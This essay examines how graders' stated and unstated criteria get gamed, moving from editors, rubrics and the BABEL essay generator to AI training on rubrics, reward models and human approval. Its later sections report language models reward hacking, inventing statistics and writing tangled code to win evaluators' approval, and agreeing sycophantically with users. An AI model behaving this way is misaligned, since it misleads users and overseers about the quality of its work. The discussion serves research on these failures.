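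A writer who has dinner with the editor's assistant may learn what the editor likes without any trial submissions. If two writers have equally good ideas but only one knows that the editor likes personal scenes, the editor's decision partly reflects whom they know.

Colleagues can pass on such knowledge without anyone meaning to cheat. *Signaling and meaning in organizational analytics* describes a company where workers gamed a performance score called TechMetric, and managers praised them when their scores rose. Researchers saw managers send low scorers for advice to the colleagues who gamed it most. A worker on friendly terms with those colleagues would presumably have learned the tricks sooner.

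### Ways to keep contributors uncertain

If a secret standard leaks through use, a grader can try replacing it. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) recommends using a secret measure once and then changing it, as examiners do with their questions. Contributors must still understand the goal, or they won't know what to work towards. An earlier version, *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020), says that some students can have an unfair advantage if they know what kinds of question usually come up, even when the questions are new.

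Graders can also randomise the weights on known criteria, much as the coin toss does. Manheim warns that random weights won't match what the grader cares about, and that people may think them unfair. Two writers could submit equally good essays and receive different verdicts because different weights were drawn.

Diversification, the use of several measures, can make gaming harder because contributors must satisfy all of them. It helps much less if the same trick works on every measure. Testing pupils in five subjects instead of two doesn't stop them cheating if they can copy in all five. An editor who asks three colleagues for their opinions gains little if all three are impressed by personal scenes.

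A grader can also choose her criteria after seeing the work. This can discourage gaming if contributors know that she may discount any measure they seem to have exploited. In an earlier version of their article, Ederer and colleagues found that choosing the weights afterwards served the principal at least as well as the coin toss. The principal saves money by paying most for whichever task the agent has neglected, so he has an extra reason not to neglect either task.

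Choosing the measures afterwards also lets a grader favour her friends and invent a justification. Manheim suggests limiting her discretion, for example by fixing a list of measures in advance and letting her change only their weights, or by having an uninvolved third party choose. He also notes that contributors learn less from late feedback.

A grader can't easily use any of these devices on the part of her standard that she can't state. For example, she can reweight research and prose, but she can't randomise the weight she gives to personal scenes if she doesn't know she is fond of them.

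### Judging employees by opinion

Employers often rely on a manager's opinion because paying by the available numbers would reward the wrong work. Prendergast (1999), in a survey of research on incentives, explains that workers paid for only some parts of a complex job put less effort into the rest. Sears, for instance, once paid its car mechanics according to the profit on repairs customers authorised, and mechanics talked customers into unnecessary repairs.

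Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, make the economic case for adding a judgment that nobody could write into an enforceable contract. They cite Lincoln Electric, which makes welding equipment and pays its workers by the piece. In a typical year, half of a worker's pay came from a bonus based partly on how cooperative, innovative and dependable management thought the worker was.

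In their model, a worker's effort affects an objective measure μ times as much as it affects the firm's value. On average μ is 1, but it varies from day to day, and only the worker can see it. If his contribution is worth £1 and the firm can pay only on the measure, its best bonus is

£1 / (1 + var(μ)).

If the variance is 1, the firm should offer a bonus of only 50p, because a larger one would encourage too much effort on days when effort raises the measure a lot but benefits the firm little. A manager who can see the worker's real contribution can reward it directly.

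The worker must then trust the firm, because no court can decide whether he was "cooperative". Suppose the firm owes him a £500 bonus, and breaking its promise would lose it £40 worth of cooperation every year from then on. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, those losses are worth £800 today, so the firm is better off paying. At 10 per cent they are worth only £400, so the firm gains by claiming he performed badly.

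Baker and colleagues first assume that the firm assesses the worker's contribution perfectly. They find that their main results also hold for imperfect assessments, but leave biased supervisors as a possible extension. Bias is the difficult part for the editor, because her opinion may be better than counting references but can still be wrong in ways that writers can learn to exploit.

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, shows one way workers can game an unstated standard. When a firm rewards workers according to a supervisor's opinion, they have an incentive to agree with her. Suppose an analyst thinks a product will fail, but knows that his manager expects it to succeed. If she judges his work partly by whether it matches her own belief, he may shade his report towards her view, and she loses the independent advice she was paying for. Agreement then acts as a surface marker that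 he can produce by learning her opinions in a meeting, without running any trials. Prendergast finds that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest.

Prendergast and Topel (1993), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, find that firms can protect themselves from biased supervisors by making pay depend less on performance, or by following bureaucratic rules they know will sometimes give the wrong result. These remedies limit what a worker gains by flattery, but also what he gains by working well. Monitoring the supervisors' decisions directly can also create yes men.

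### When silence helps

Secrecy works best when a grader can check the substance but doesn't have time to check all of it. Suppose an essay makes five factual claims. After it arrives, the editor picks one at random, spends an afternoon checking it, and rejects the essay if the writer made that claim up. If the fee is £500 and she would otherwise have accepted the essay, each invented claim costs him £100 in expected income. He therefore does better to research any claim that takes less than £100 worth of his time, even if he doesn't mind risk. If she told him in advance which claim she would check, he could safely invent the other four.

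The grader can announce this procedure without weakening it, as long as she keeps secret which claim she will check. Knowing which claim she checked last time won't help the person being graded next time, and neither will asking her assistant, because she hasn't chosen yet.

Leaving a standard unstated gives much weaker protection against gaming when the graders' taste is fixed. It may be enough for a one-time prize with new judges, private verdicts and entrants who don't know one another. At a magazine that prints its acceptances every month under the same editor, it mostly slows gaming and favours regular contributors and people with friends on the staff.

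## Whether writing the criteria down prevents gaming

An editor who has given up on keeping her criteria secret can instead tell writers exactly what she wants. The rationale is that gaming is largely her own fault, because she asked for "insight" without naming the several qualities she had in mind, so writers supplied whichever ones they guessed.

Suppose a car dealer pays his staff for each car they sell, and they start selling cars at a loss. He wanted profit as well as sales but didn't say so. If he pays for profit too, that trick stops working. Anyone who relies on a word like "good" could likewise work out which qualities the word stands for, imagine how someone might supply some of them without the others, and add whatever is missing to the criteria.

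This is sensible advice for the dealer, who knew all along that he wanted profit, but it is harder to follow for a grader who doesn't know what she has left out. People wanted to measure heat for centuries before they had a physical definition of temperature, and "good" is presumably more complicated. People also overlook qualities that nearly all work has. An editor might not think to require that scenes from a writer's own life really happened until somebody sends her an invented one.

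### What a list leaves out

Universities have tried this remedy on a large scale, and some require staff to mark with fixed criteria. Sadler (2009) argues in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* that these criteria cannot capture the quality of open-ended work such as essays. He compares *analytic* marking, in which the marker scores each criterion separately and combines the scores by a rule, with *holistic* marking, in which she judges the work as a whole and refers to criteria afterwards to explain the grade.

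Sadler describes six anomalies in analytic marking, which he explored in conversations with university teachers. Markers often decide on a grade first and then choose criterion scores to fit it. They may find an essay brilliant although it isn't outstanding on every criterion, or mediocre although it does well on all of them. Many then adjust the scores until the total agrees with their overall judgment. Sometimes they can name the quality that made the difference, but it isn't one of the published criteria, and by publishing those criteria they have in effect promised to use no others.

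The other anomalies concern the criteria. Criteria that seemed distinct when written down become hard to tell apart during marking. Different teachers use different lists for the same kind of work. Markers who agree on an essay's grade may disagree about its score on each criterion, so a student who uses those scores to improve her next essay may be following one marker's interpretation of the criteria.

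Sadler's main explanation is that any list of criteria is a sample from a larger pool. Published lists for essays commonly contain 6 to 12 criteria, but he once collected more than 50 from such lists and could have found more. Other criteria may be missing because nobody can put them into words.

He also proposes a demanding test of whether a list is complete. Nobody should be able to find or create an outstanding work that fails to excel on some criterion, or a work that is strong on every criterion but isn't good. The second half of the test can be used to check for gaming. Before publishing a rubric, a marker could spend an afternoon trying to write a bad essay that earns full marks.

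### When good scores add up to a bad essay

Even a list with the right criteria can give the wrong grade if the marker simply adds up the scores. If a tutor gives up to 20 marks for each of five criteria, a student who answers a different question from the one set could lose the marks for relevance but still pass on the other four.

| Criterion | Score out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Answers the question | 2 |
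| Structure | 18 |
| Use of evidence | 17 |
| Style | 18 |
| Referencing | 20 |
| Total | 75 out of 100 |

Sadler thinks that good presentation cannot make up for barely addressing the task, and that giving credit for the presentation misleads the student. A rule requiring at least 8 marks on every criterion would fail an essay that barely addressed the task, even if its total was 75, a first-class mark at most British universities. But he suspects that markers' intuitive rules are more complicated, and may differ between grades without the markers knowing.

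Criteria can also interact. A confident tone improves an essay with strong evidence and makes one with weak evidence worse, but a grader who adds up separate scores gives it the same credit in both. Six criteria form 15 pairs and 42 larger combinations, which is too many to write a rule for each.

### Evidence on the two kinds of marking

Sadler does not count how often his anomalies occur. He accepts that holistic marking also has serious faults. A marker's grade can depend on the quality of the essays she read before, what she knows about the student, or how tired she is. He expects analytic marking to share some of these faults, since each criterion score is also a judgment.

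In some other fields, formulas have predicted outcomes as well as experts or better. Sadler thinks this research offers little help with essays, because nobody has an independent measure of an essay's quality to test a formula against. But without such a measure, it is also hard to show that holistic judgment is better than a formula.

*Modeling Holistic Marks With Analytic Rubrics* (2019) makes a similar criticism, calling the claims for holistic marking largely unsubstantiated. Some of the studies it reviews found that markers agreed more closely when marking holistically, and others found the reverse. The most recent review it cites concluded that neither method was better for reliability, validity or learning. Holistic marks can also hide differences in the criteria that markers use.

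The study used 3,436 results from exam essays in a British university department. Markers rated each essay on a list of criteria but decided the overall mark holistically. Staff also said how much they expected each criterion to count. A statistical model estimated how closely each criterion was tied to the marks, and its ranking of the top criteria differed from the staff's.

The department might have misinformed students about what earned marks if it had published the staff's weights. But the markers may have chosen their ratings to fit the overall mark, as Sadler describes. If so, the model's weights don't show what influenced the markers either.

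### Top marks for nonsense

It is hard to know whether a human marker is following her list, but a computer program has to follow its formula. E-rater, which scores essays for the American company Educational Testing Service (ETS), measures features such as the length and rarity of an essay's words and the number and length of its sections. It combines these features using weights chosen to match the scores human readers gave earlier essays.

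In 2014 Les Perelman, a critic of timed essay tests, and three undergraduates built the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language (BABEL) Generator to fool essay-scoring programs. It takes up to three keywords and produces a meaningless essay full of long, rare words. One essay includes the question "Why is imaginativeness so pulverous to happenstance?" Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, reports that the work took four weeks, with one meeting a week. BABEL's essays got high scores from all four programs the group could access: e-rater, Lightside, My Access and EASE. One essay scored 5.4 out of 6, in the 90th percentile (Education Week, 2014).

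Perelman also submitted BABEL essays to a practice website for the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an American test for applicants to graduate school. *BABEL Generator* lists e-rater's scores for 38 of the essays.

| Score out of 6 | Number of essays | Length in words |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16 | 896 to 998 |
| 5 | 18 | 558 to 998 |
| 4 | 4 | 481 to 536 |

Every essay in the list scored at least 4, and only the four shortest scored exactly 4. The website's comments on top-scoring essays included praise for "a clear and insightful position".

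The grader here was software with explicit proxies, so the result doesn't show that a person with a rubric would make the same mistake. Anyone who reads a BABEL essay can see that it is nonsense. On the real GRE, a human reader also scored each essay, and if that score differed too much from e-rater's, a second reader's score replaced e-rater's. BABEL does show that a formula can agree well with human readers on essays by people trying to write well, and fail completely on other essays.

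ETS responded by building a detector. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, generated 106,239 BABEL essays for five writing tasks. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5 and flagged none as suspicious. The researchers then trained a program to tell BABEL essays from students' essays, using the same features e-rater uses for scoring. It correctly classified all 41,260 essays in a test set.

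The detector also raised few false alarms. It flagged 90 of 434,656 real exam essays, according to the counts for the separate tasks. (The abstract gives 76, the count for only one task.) Human readers had given all but one of the flagged essays the lowest score or had judged them impossible to score.

Perelman replied that the detector solves a problem that doesn't exist, because no student could run BABEL during an exam. But a student could memorise long words and pad her paragraphs, and he thinks the detector would almost certainly miss that. He also pointed out that a newer version of e-rater still gave nearly all the BABEL essays a 5 on one of the five tasks. Cahill and colleagues agree that students are unlikely to write anything like a BABEL essay, and that an essay that is only partly nonsense may be harder to detect.

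How much students gain from milder versions of the trick is less clear. In an earlier ETS experiment, researchers replaced up to 5 per cent of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and e-rater's score stayed the same for 80 to 90 per cent of the essays. Perelman objects that 5 per cent is only ten words in a 200-word essay.

He also cites an ETS study in which e-rater scored essays by test-takers in mainland China more than half a point higher than human readers did. The ETS researchers suggested this might be because some coaching schools teach students to memorise long passages. A human reader may notice that such a passage is slightly off the topic, but e-rater would score its grammar and structure highly. Another possible reason, according to Perelman, is that e-rater misses many of the errors these students make with articles such as "a" and "the".

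### How a rubric becomes a reward

AI developers now use written criteria to train language models on questions that have no single correct answer. Each question comes with its own rubric, and a model judge decides whether an answer meets each item. The reward is

R = (weight of wanted items present + weight of unwanted items absent) / (total weight),

so it lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose someone asks how to stop a tap dripping, and the rubric has three items: the answer mentions turning off the water (weight 5), names a worn washer as a likely cause (3), and explains how to fit a new one (2). One answer starts with taking the tap apart, names a worn washer as the likely cause, explains how to replace it, and mentions only in the last line that the water should be off. It meets all three items and gets the full reward of 1, but anyone who follows its steps in order will flood the bathroom.

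The rubric's author can add an unwanted item, "tells her to open the tap before turning off the water", with a weight of 4. The bad answer's reward then falls to 10/14, or about 0.71, while an answer with the steps in the right order still gets 1. Specifying more helps in this case, but only if the author thinks of the flood and the judge detects the order of the steps.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied these two problems separately. They trained a fairly small, 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap but makes many mistakes, in some runs and a stronger model in others. A panel of three much more capable models checked the judges' decisions.

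At each check, the researchers calculated the share of rubric items the judge had just started crediting that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39 to 65 per cent for medical questions and from 63 to 75 per cent for scientific ones. With the stronger judge it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent and did not rise.

Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. They accepted half of a two-part requirement, gave credit for claims that an answer only implied, or accepted something on roughly the right topic. In the tap example, a judge might credit an answer with explaining how to fit a washer because it discusses washers at length.

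A better judge did not solve the problem of items missing from the rubric. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, but judges without it preferred those from before training. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports these preferences on 85.8 and 78.4 per cent of questions, respectively, in what appears to be the same experiment. The judges without the rubric rated the trained model's answers as more complete, but less accurate, much less concise and worse overall.

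About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight was on items that checked for a particular statement. A longer answer is more likely to include such statements, and an error loses no points unless an item covers it. However, the link between these items and worse answers is only a correlation, and the judges without a rubric were also AI models, which have biases of their own.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out random rubric items at each training step so that the model can't fit itself to one fixed list. Like the random weights a grader might use, this can't add an item that nobody wrote. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to fix defects in the rubric before training begins, which is closer to what the car dealer did.

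### Must every list leave something out?

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that no amount of repair will prevent gaming. Their main proof assumes that work has several qualities, that the evaluation covers only some of them, and that the AI system responds to the evaluation and has limited effort. They conclude that the system will put too little effort into the qualities the evaluation leaves out.

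In their model, the weight that a system gives to a quality is

λr + (1 − λ)w if the evaluation covers it, and (1 − λ)w if it does not,

where w is how much the quality matters to the developer, r is how much the evaluation rewards it, and λ is how far the evaluation, rather than the developer's real aims, drives the system's behaviour.

Suppose two qualities, completeness and accuracy, matter equally, but the evaluation covers only completeness. Suppose also that w and r are both 1, and that each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. Splitting effort equally would then be best. If λ is 0.5, the system puts 80 per cent of its effort into completeness and 20 per cent into accuracy, and the total value of its work is 5 per cent below the best possible. If λ is 0.9, it puts only 1 per cent into accuracy, and the loss is 23 per cent. So even if some loss is inevitable,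 it may be small.

The model also assumes that effort on one quality does nothing for the others. Checking a fact, however, can make an answer both more accurate and more complete. Wang and Huang accept that such overlaps reduce the loss, though they expect some loss to remain. They report no experiments, and their proof compares the result with an ideal division of effort, not with what would happen without a list, so it doesn't show that graders would do better without a rubric.

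They also consider the objection that a grader could give one overall score that takes everything into account. They reply that a single score carries too little information, because the system can improve in only one direction. This seems mistaken, because in their own model the developer's real aim is also a single number, a weighted sum of all the qualities. An overall score that responded to every quality in the right proportion would therefore cause no distortion. The distortion comes from qualities that don't affect the score. A holistic judgment may take in more qualities than a list does, including some the grader can't name, but it may also respond to surface markers that a sensible person would leave off a list.

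Wang and Huang's argument is more worrying for AI systems that use many tools, because the tools can go wrong in combination. Ten tools form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950. Wang and Huang also assume that some fixed share of these pairs brings new qualities to check. If the evaluation budget grows more slowly than the number of pairs, the share of qualities it covers will shrink towards zero.

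### Rewarding the right reasons

A grader can give reasons for each verdict instead of listing criteria in advance. Some reward models write a critique of two answers and then choose the better one. Developers usually train these models only on whether they chose correctly, and a model that guesses between two answers will be right half the time.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found that 20 to 30 per cent of correct choices came with flawed critiques, even from leading models of 2025. In one example, a model preferred the better of two answers about the French Revolution for its structure and said both were factually correct. A human critic preferred the same answer because the other contained historical errors.

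Wang and colleagues therefore also rewarded critiques for matching those written by people. One way to measure a match is *recall*, the share of the human critic's points that the model also makes. A model can raise its recall by making more criticisms, but this lowers its *precision*, the share of its points that match a human one. F1 combines the two measures as 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall.

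Suppose the human critic made three points.

| The model's critique | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| makes 4 points, of which 2 match | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| makes 30 points, of which 3 match | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

A reader would learn more from the shorter critique, but recall favours the longer one. In a test on 49 critiques, a version of recall was the most accurate measure of whether a critique was sound, with 46 correct results. Wang and colleagues instead chose a version of F1 that was correct on 42. It used a cheaper model, and they had found that recall tended to cause reward hacking, which is gaming by a model in training. So a measure that is very accurate on existing work can still be a poor choice for training.

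Two reward models rewarded for giving reasons that matched a person's outperformed versions trained only on their choices. But a model can learn to give the reasons a person would give without using them to make its choice.

### Lists of warning signs

Wikipedia's editors publish a list of signs of AI writing, which helps them find text that may need closer checking. Other people have since given the list to AI systems as a set of things to avoid. The signs include habits of style that matter less in an encyclopaedia than true claims and real sources.

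An AI system that follows the list may write a better article, because vague praise is a fault in any article. But it can also remove every sign while leaving an invented source in place, and editors will then be less likely to notice the article. The published list remains useful for catching people who carelessly paste in AI text, as long as editors don't treat the absence of signs as evidence that an article is sound.

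### What is worth writing down

A criterion is safest to publish when the easiest way to meet it is to do what the grader wants. If somebody checks quotations against their sources, a writer trying to game the rule "Every quotation must match its source" will end up quoting accurately. "Open with a personal scene" is less safe to publish, because a writer can follow it without having anything to say.

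Minimum requirements and serious faults are also worth stating. Contributors can't avoid a fault they don't know about. If any invented source means rejection, a writer can't make up for one with elegant prose. Publishing such rules also helps newcomers who have no friends on the magazine's staff.

Listing criteria such as "insightful" or "well argued" does little harm, but it also does little to prevent gaming, because the grader still has to recognise insight when she applies them. Breaking them into smaller items makes them easier to check but usually also easier to fake. The editor can still write such items down for her own use. For example, she might note her reasons for each acceptance, find that half of them mention the opening scene, and prefer not to publish what she has learned about her taste.

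She should also tell writers that meeting every published criterion doesn't guarantee acceptance. Sadler notes that universities rarely include such a clause, so a marker who spots a hollow essay that meets the criteria has no proper way to mark it down. The clause would also let her mark down an essay because she dislikes its author, so she should have to explain any use of it to a colleague who has read the essay.

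## AI systems trained and ranked on human approval

A language model in training has far more chances to learn what its grader likes than a writer who sells an editor thirty essays a year. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model that answered legal questions received about 15,000 scores in one training run.

A model trained with RLHF learns a standard from raters' verdicts, without any explanation of them. If raters prefer answers with headings, headings will become more common whether or not they make the answers more useful. This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone.

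On 320 questions not seen in training, the legal model went from right to wrong on 141 and from wrong to right on only 4. Yet its answers contained more citations and legal jargon, and were 86 words longer on average. The scores came from a proxy rather than people, so we don't know how many lawyers these answers would have fooled.

### Where the comparison with a writer fails

A writer may spend an extra evening improving an idea for his own satisfaction, even if no editor can detect the added insight. RLHF has no counterpart to this motive, so training does nothing to encourage a change that makes answers more accurate but doesn't raise their scores.

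The writer adds a personal scene because that is quicker than having an idea. A model saves no time by skipping the research, but training still produces some changes sooner than others. Ending every answer with a summary is a single habit that might raise scores on all subjects, while becoming more accurate about tax law, medicine and bicycle repair takes many separate improvements.

An editor would probably tire of personal scenes by the fiftieth, but a reward model gives an answer the same score no matter how many similar ones it has already scored, at least until someone retrains it.

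Developers also usually pool many people's ratings. If one rater likes semicolons and the others don't care, her taste will have little effect on the reward model. But pooling doesn't remove a weakness that most raters share.

RLHF training can exploit two kinds of error. Raters sometimes misjudge the substance of an answer, and the reward model sometimes mispredicts the raters' verdicts. The second kind is cheaper to study because a researcher can replace the raters with another model.

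### Selecting too hard on predicted approval

The simplest way to use a reward model is *best-of-n* selection, which requires no further training of the language model. A developer asks for n answers to the same question, scores them all with the reward model and keeps the one with the highest score. This is like an editor asking a writer for twenty versions of an essay and buying the most impressive one.

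Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as n, the number of answers to choose from, grows. Paying people to judge so many answers would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human raters. Gao and colleagues treated its scores, which they called "gold", as true quality. They used its choices between pairs of answers to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then selected answers by the smaller models' scores and checked the winners' gold scores.

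For best-of-n selection, the results followed the formula

R = d(α − βd).

R is the average true quality of the selected answers, in standard deviations above the starting model's average. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how much the selected answers differ, as a distribution, from what the starting model would normally produce. For best-of-n, the KL divergence depends only on n:

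KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The constant α is how fast quality rises with d at first, and β sets how fast that rise slows. Both depend on the reward model. Quality peaks when α − 2βd = 0, which gives d = α/(2β) and R = α²/(4β).

If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which means a KL divergence of 4 and about 147 answers per question.

| Answers per question (n) | KL divergence | d | True quality of the selected answer (R) |
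|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Selecting from ten answers gives 83 per cent of the best possible gain. Beyond 147 answers, adding more makes the selected answer worse, and at 60,000 a third of the gain is lost. The reward model's score for the selected answer keeps rising throughout, so a developer who looked only at that score would not notice the decline.

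Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested its prediction for n = 60,000. Because they fixed the formula in advance, its success there is better evidence than a close fit to data they had already seen.

When they trained the language model by reinforcement learning instead, true quality followed

R = d(α − β ln d),

which also rises and then falls. Reinforcement learning moved the model much further from its starting point for the same gain, so a value of d that is excessive under one method may be harmless under the other.

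### Why quality falls

Ordinary noise can't explain the fall. In the earlier example of regressional failure, an essay that seemed two units above the mean was, on average, only one unit above it. One that seemed four units above the mean would be, on average, two units above it. Both essays would disappoint the editor, but on average she never does worse by choosing the more impressive one.

Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from extremal failure. Suppose no answer in a reward model's training data ran beyond a page, so longer answers were always better. The model may then give a high score to a ten-page answer that nobody wants. An answer that strange rarely turns up among a few candidates, but it does among thousands.

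Larger reward models had a smaller β, so quality took longer to decline. More data helped too, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Larger language models gained less from selection, perhaps because they had less room to improve, but the gap between predicted and true quality was about the same as for smaller ones.

A developer can also collect fresh ratings of the changed model's answers and train a new reward model on them. If α and β stay the same, dividing a distance d into k equal rounds adds βd ln k to the final quality under reinforcement learning. Going from one round to two then helps as much as going from two to four. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise says that repeated retraining slows the decline but helps less each time.

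### Later tests of the curve

Some newer methods train a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with about half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length during training did not stop the decline and may have made it worse; a model corrected for one known marker can still exploit others.

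*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold scores, and smaller reward models learned from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest true quality they could reach grew roughly with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons.

If the best achievable gain in quality is proportional to √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons, increasing the data from a thousand comparisons to a million raises that gain by only 41 per cent. For the smallest reward models, a formula using ln M fitted almost as well, so it is more certain that growth is slow than that it follows a square root. Aouad and colleagues also conclude that developers should let a model move further from its starting point only as the logarithm of the amount of data grows.

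Stronger selection by a reward model doesn't always make true quality rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount. It still ranks the answers correctly, so stronger selection can't make the expected result worse. The paper also cites work by Khalaf and colleagues in which true quality can keep improving, fall immediately, or fall and then recover, depending on how the reward model errs. But *Rubric Dropout* reports the same rise and fall with rubric rewards.

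AI models produced the gold scores in the experiments by Gao and Aouad, and the test of direct methods measured quality by GPT-4's verdicts. These experiments show how a learned grader fails to match another grader. Gao and colleagues point out that their results don't cover cases where people choose answers that only appear to be what they want. If raters do this, a model could earn higher ratings while its answers got worse.

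### Training a model to convince people

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested people on tasks with known answers. In the first task, a model read a passage (about 5,000 tokens on average), chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the second, a model wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed every test in the benchmark.

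Thirty-five people experienced in reading and question-answering judged the arguments, with the passage in front of them and three minutes for each decision. Ten students with Python programming experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could write and run their own tests. Judges earned more money for correct verdicts.

For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts about such arguments and one trained on general preferences between chatbot answers. For programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

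After training, people approved of the models' work more often, but the work was hardly more correct. The table shows how often people accepted wrong answers, counting only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | After RLHF | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 |
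| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 |

The paper's abstract gives the increases as 24.1% and 18.3%, but these are percentage points. The relative increases are about 59% and 62%. With the specific reward model, people's verdicts were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, which is worse than random guessing.

The trained question-answering model invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less often. In one case it supported a wrong answer with made-up statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code, so people tended to test the programs instead of reading them. One program passed all four tests that an evaluator wrote but only 27 per cent of the benchmark's tests.

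The evaluators put in as much effort after the model was trained as before. They used all three minutes on the questions both times, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for being correct. These models improved, and they misled people much less when they were wrong. This suggests that the faulty rewards caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

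### A failed replication

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models received the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but not the story. An appendix to the original paper lists these inputs, but the main text doesn't discuss the story's omission. The reward models could therefore score an argument on whether it sounded good, but could not check it against the story.

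The language model did not have much more information, because the code cut each story to its first few hundred tokens. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough to answer the question, and it classified about 86 to 88 per cent as insufficient. When they reran the original training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98 per cent of the time. With so little information, it could raise its score only by arguing well for a guess.

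They then corrected the experiment by giving both models the full story, which required a newer language model that could read longer texts, and by having the model reason before it chose an answer. Accuracy rose from 49 per cent before training to 72 per cent afterwards, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at around 50.

Another run used the newer model and the new instructions but again withheld most of the story. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the model needed the story to improve. But accuracy did not fall as the reward rose, whereas it had in the rerun of the original experiment. The fall in that rerun may therefore have depended on the older model or its instructions as well as on the missing text.

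Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings, question answering with the general reward model, and did no human study. Nobody has shown that people would judge the corrected model's wrong answers more accurately. They only inspected the set-up of the programming task, and found that it cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but argue that this experiment is weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF leads models to do so.

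The original researchers replied that they had meant the supervision to be flawed. People with little time can't check every answer against a long article, and a reward model that doesn't see the article imitates this. They said they had not told the model to deceive anyone or rewarded deception as such. They also said that shortening texts is common in popular training software, and that it is useful to know how such details affect people later.

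### What a grader without the evidence can reward

The human evaluators could not have read everything, as the paper says. A passage of 5,000 tokens has perhaps 3,800 words, which would take about fifteen minutes to read at 250 words a minute. But in three minutes someone can search a passage for a quotation and find that it isn't there. A reward model that has never seen the passage can't do that, so it is a much worse grader than a hurried person who has the text.

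In the earlier formula for the editor's verdict, p was the weight she could put on substance. For a reward model without the story, p is close to zero. The contributor was also at a disadvantage, because without most of the story, effort spent on finding the right answer produced almost nothing. If an hour spent on substance yields none, spending it only on markers earns a better verdict unless the grader ignores them completely.

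Suppose a human rater has to compare two summaries of a contract without seeing the contract. The summaries are identical except that one gives the tenant's notice period as 30 days and the other as 60. She has no reason to prefer the correct one. She can reward clear writing, a confident tone and a lack of contradictions, so training a model on her verdicts will produce more of those. She may still catch some errors from general knowledge, such as a notice period of 30 years.

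Part of this criticism doesn't apply to the programming result, because the reward came from running the programs. That result is good evidence that rewarding programs that pass two easy tests produces programs that can also pass the easy tests people write for themselves, but it rests on only ten evaluators. I would not use these experiments to estimate how much ordinary RLHF misleads people.

### Agreeing with the user

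Agreement is a marker that a model can produce on any subject. In Prendergast's theory of "yes men", an analyst similarly shades his report towards what his manager already believes. Suppose people who state a view in their question are right 80 per cent of the time. A rater who can't check the answers, and approves those that agree with the user, will usually approve true ones. But a model that learns always to agree will be wrong in the other 20 per cent of cases, when the user most needs correcting.

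AI researchers call this behaviour *sycophancy*. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), an early and influential study, found it in five AI assistants across four kinds of writing task. Existing data on people's preferences suggested why, since people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Selecting answers by a reward model's scores sometimes made them less truthful.

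Those assistants are now old, and later work has complicated the explanation. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of openly available models from different stages of training. Models trained only to predict text largely did not drop correct answers when the user objected, but every version with further training did. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of these later versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

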